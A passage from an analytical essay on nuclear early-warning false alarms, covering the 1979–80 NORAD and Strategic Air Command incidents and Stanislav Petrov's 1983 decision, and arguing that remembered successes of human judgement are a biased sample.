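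Brown concluded that the system had put human judgement "in a position to override computer mistakes". The evidence partly supports this, but he was defending a system he was responsible for. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) adds that ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. According to the headline of a later Archive document collection, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes.

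Two smaller incidents in March 1980 show how much it helps to know that a test is under way. On 5 March a radar site's computer treated a simulated missile as real, and on 6 March an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly and sent out test data as real. A general was watching each test at NORAD, and participants in the second had received 72 hours' notice. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), staff recognised both errors at once and no forces reacted. However, people given advance notice might expect false data and dismiss a real warning.

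#### June 1980

The false alarm of 3 June 1980 shows that people can doubt a reading and still act on it. Podvig (2023) reconstructed the night in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, using documents that disagree on some details. The table gives his approximate times in US Eastern time. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) controlled the bombers and land-based missiles.

| Time | False display | Response |
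|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC: 2, then 200 missiles from submarines | |
| 2:27 | | SAC orders crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected an attack |
| 2:29 | SAC display clears | Crews stop the engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | SAC: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
| 2:37 | Pentagon: 200 missiles from submarines | |
| 2:39 | | Pentagon starts a conference with the other command posts |
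| 2:40 | | NORAD judges the information false |
| 2:49 | | Pentagon raises the conference to a formal threat assessment |
| 2:51 | | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:57 | | Conference ends |

The cause appears to have been a failed 46-cent computer chip. NORAD constantly sent the other centres messages giving the number of missiles detected, normally zero, partly to check that the lines were working. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, so this check on the lines became a new source of false data.

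The satellite and radar data that SAC and the Pentagon received directly showed no attack. Hart and Goldwater reported that by the time of the conference every command post was convinced the information was false, and that the Pentagon raised the conference's level to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig thinks this account is too generous and that the officers followed their checklists when they could have ended the episode much sooner.

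Starting the engines is easier to defend, because it was reversible and a few minutes' delay would have done enormous harm if the attack had been real. But an attacker could have produced that response without convincing anyone, by creating a doubt that was reason enough to act under the procedures.

Three days later the false data returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that some bomber crews again started their engines. This time NORAD formally rejected the warning in under four minutes, but SAC kept its alert going for another 13 minutes. The Joint Chiefs then ordered forces not to increase their readiness in response to computer-generated data unless data directly from the sensors confirmed the threat. The order required officers on duty to check an independent channel before acting,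 instead of leaving that check to their discretion.

#### How much depended on calm

NORAD told Hart and Goldwater that its computers or communications equipment produced false information two or three times a year. If an officer had put the chance of a real attack at one in a thousand per year, a warning seen only on the display would have been about 2,500 times more likely to be false than real. In a crisis with a 1 percent chance of attack within the week, it would have been only about five times more likely to be false. A reasonable officer would therefore take the same display much more seriously in a crisis.

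The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly argues, according to the National Security Archive, that officials might have launched bombers or done worse if political tension had been higher or the Soviet Union had happened to test missiles at the same time. The officers had access to the sensor data by design, but they were lucky in the timing.

A well-known story about these alarms also shows the limits of memory. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to 9 November 1979, but Podvig links the 3 a.m. call to June 1980. Documents written within days of the alarms are better evidence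 of what people knew at each moment.

### Stanislav Petrov in 1983

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a warning centre south of Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes this as a period of high political tension. Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

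Petrov had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, so an attack with only five seemed implausible. He also distrusted the satellites. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as an engineer who spent most of his time improving the warning system's software and worked regular shifts at the centre. The system had entered service in 1982 before it was fully ready. Another officer might have known less about its faults.

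Ground radar showed nothing unusual, but Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that radar would not have detected real missiles until minutes later. The lack of a radar warning was therefore weak evidence when Petrov had to decide. He relied much more on his own judgement than the American officers did, and his reasons would have been less useful against a deliberate deception. An attacker who knew that five missiles looked implausible could have simulated hundreds, as the American test program did by accident in 1979.

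Analysts disagree about how close the alarm came to causing a war. Petrov could not launch missiles himself. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought that Soviet leaders would have decided to retaliate if they had received a report of an attack. Podvig argues that Soviet forces were organised to absorb an attack before responding. If Podvig is right, Petrov's judgement was still correct, but there were other safeguards to prevent a mistaken report from leading to a launch.

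### Why remembered successes are a poor sample

People stopped false warnings from leading to a nuclear launch in October and November 1979, twice in June 1980 and once in 1983. These five cases do not prove that human judgement is as dependable as they make it look. Even if they were a random sample, the risk of failure could still be high. If people had a 45 percent chance of failing each time, they would still succeed five times in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

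These alarms are not a random sample, because if one of them had started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. The surviving record would therefore consist of successes whatever the true failure rate. Many minor errors are also missing, because before June 1980 NORAD did not record false messages from its own computers and communications equipment.

The bias is even stronger for deliberate attacks, because a semantic attack works only as long as its victims believe the data. Attacks that people catch become known, but successful ones may be mistaken for equipment faults or bad luck. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know which readings are false and can count the ones people miss. In the Duke test, people missed 22 percent of the attacks even though they had a warning, a working camera and a large error to find.
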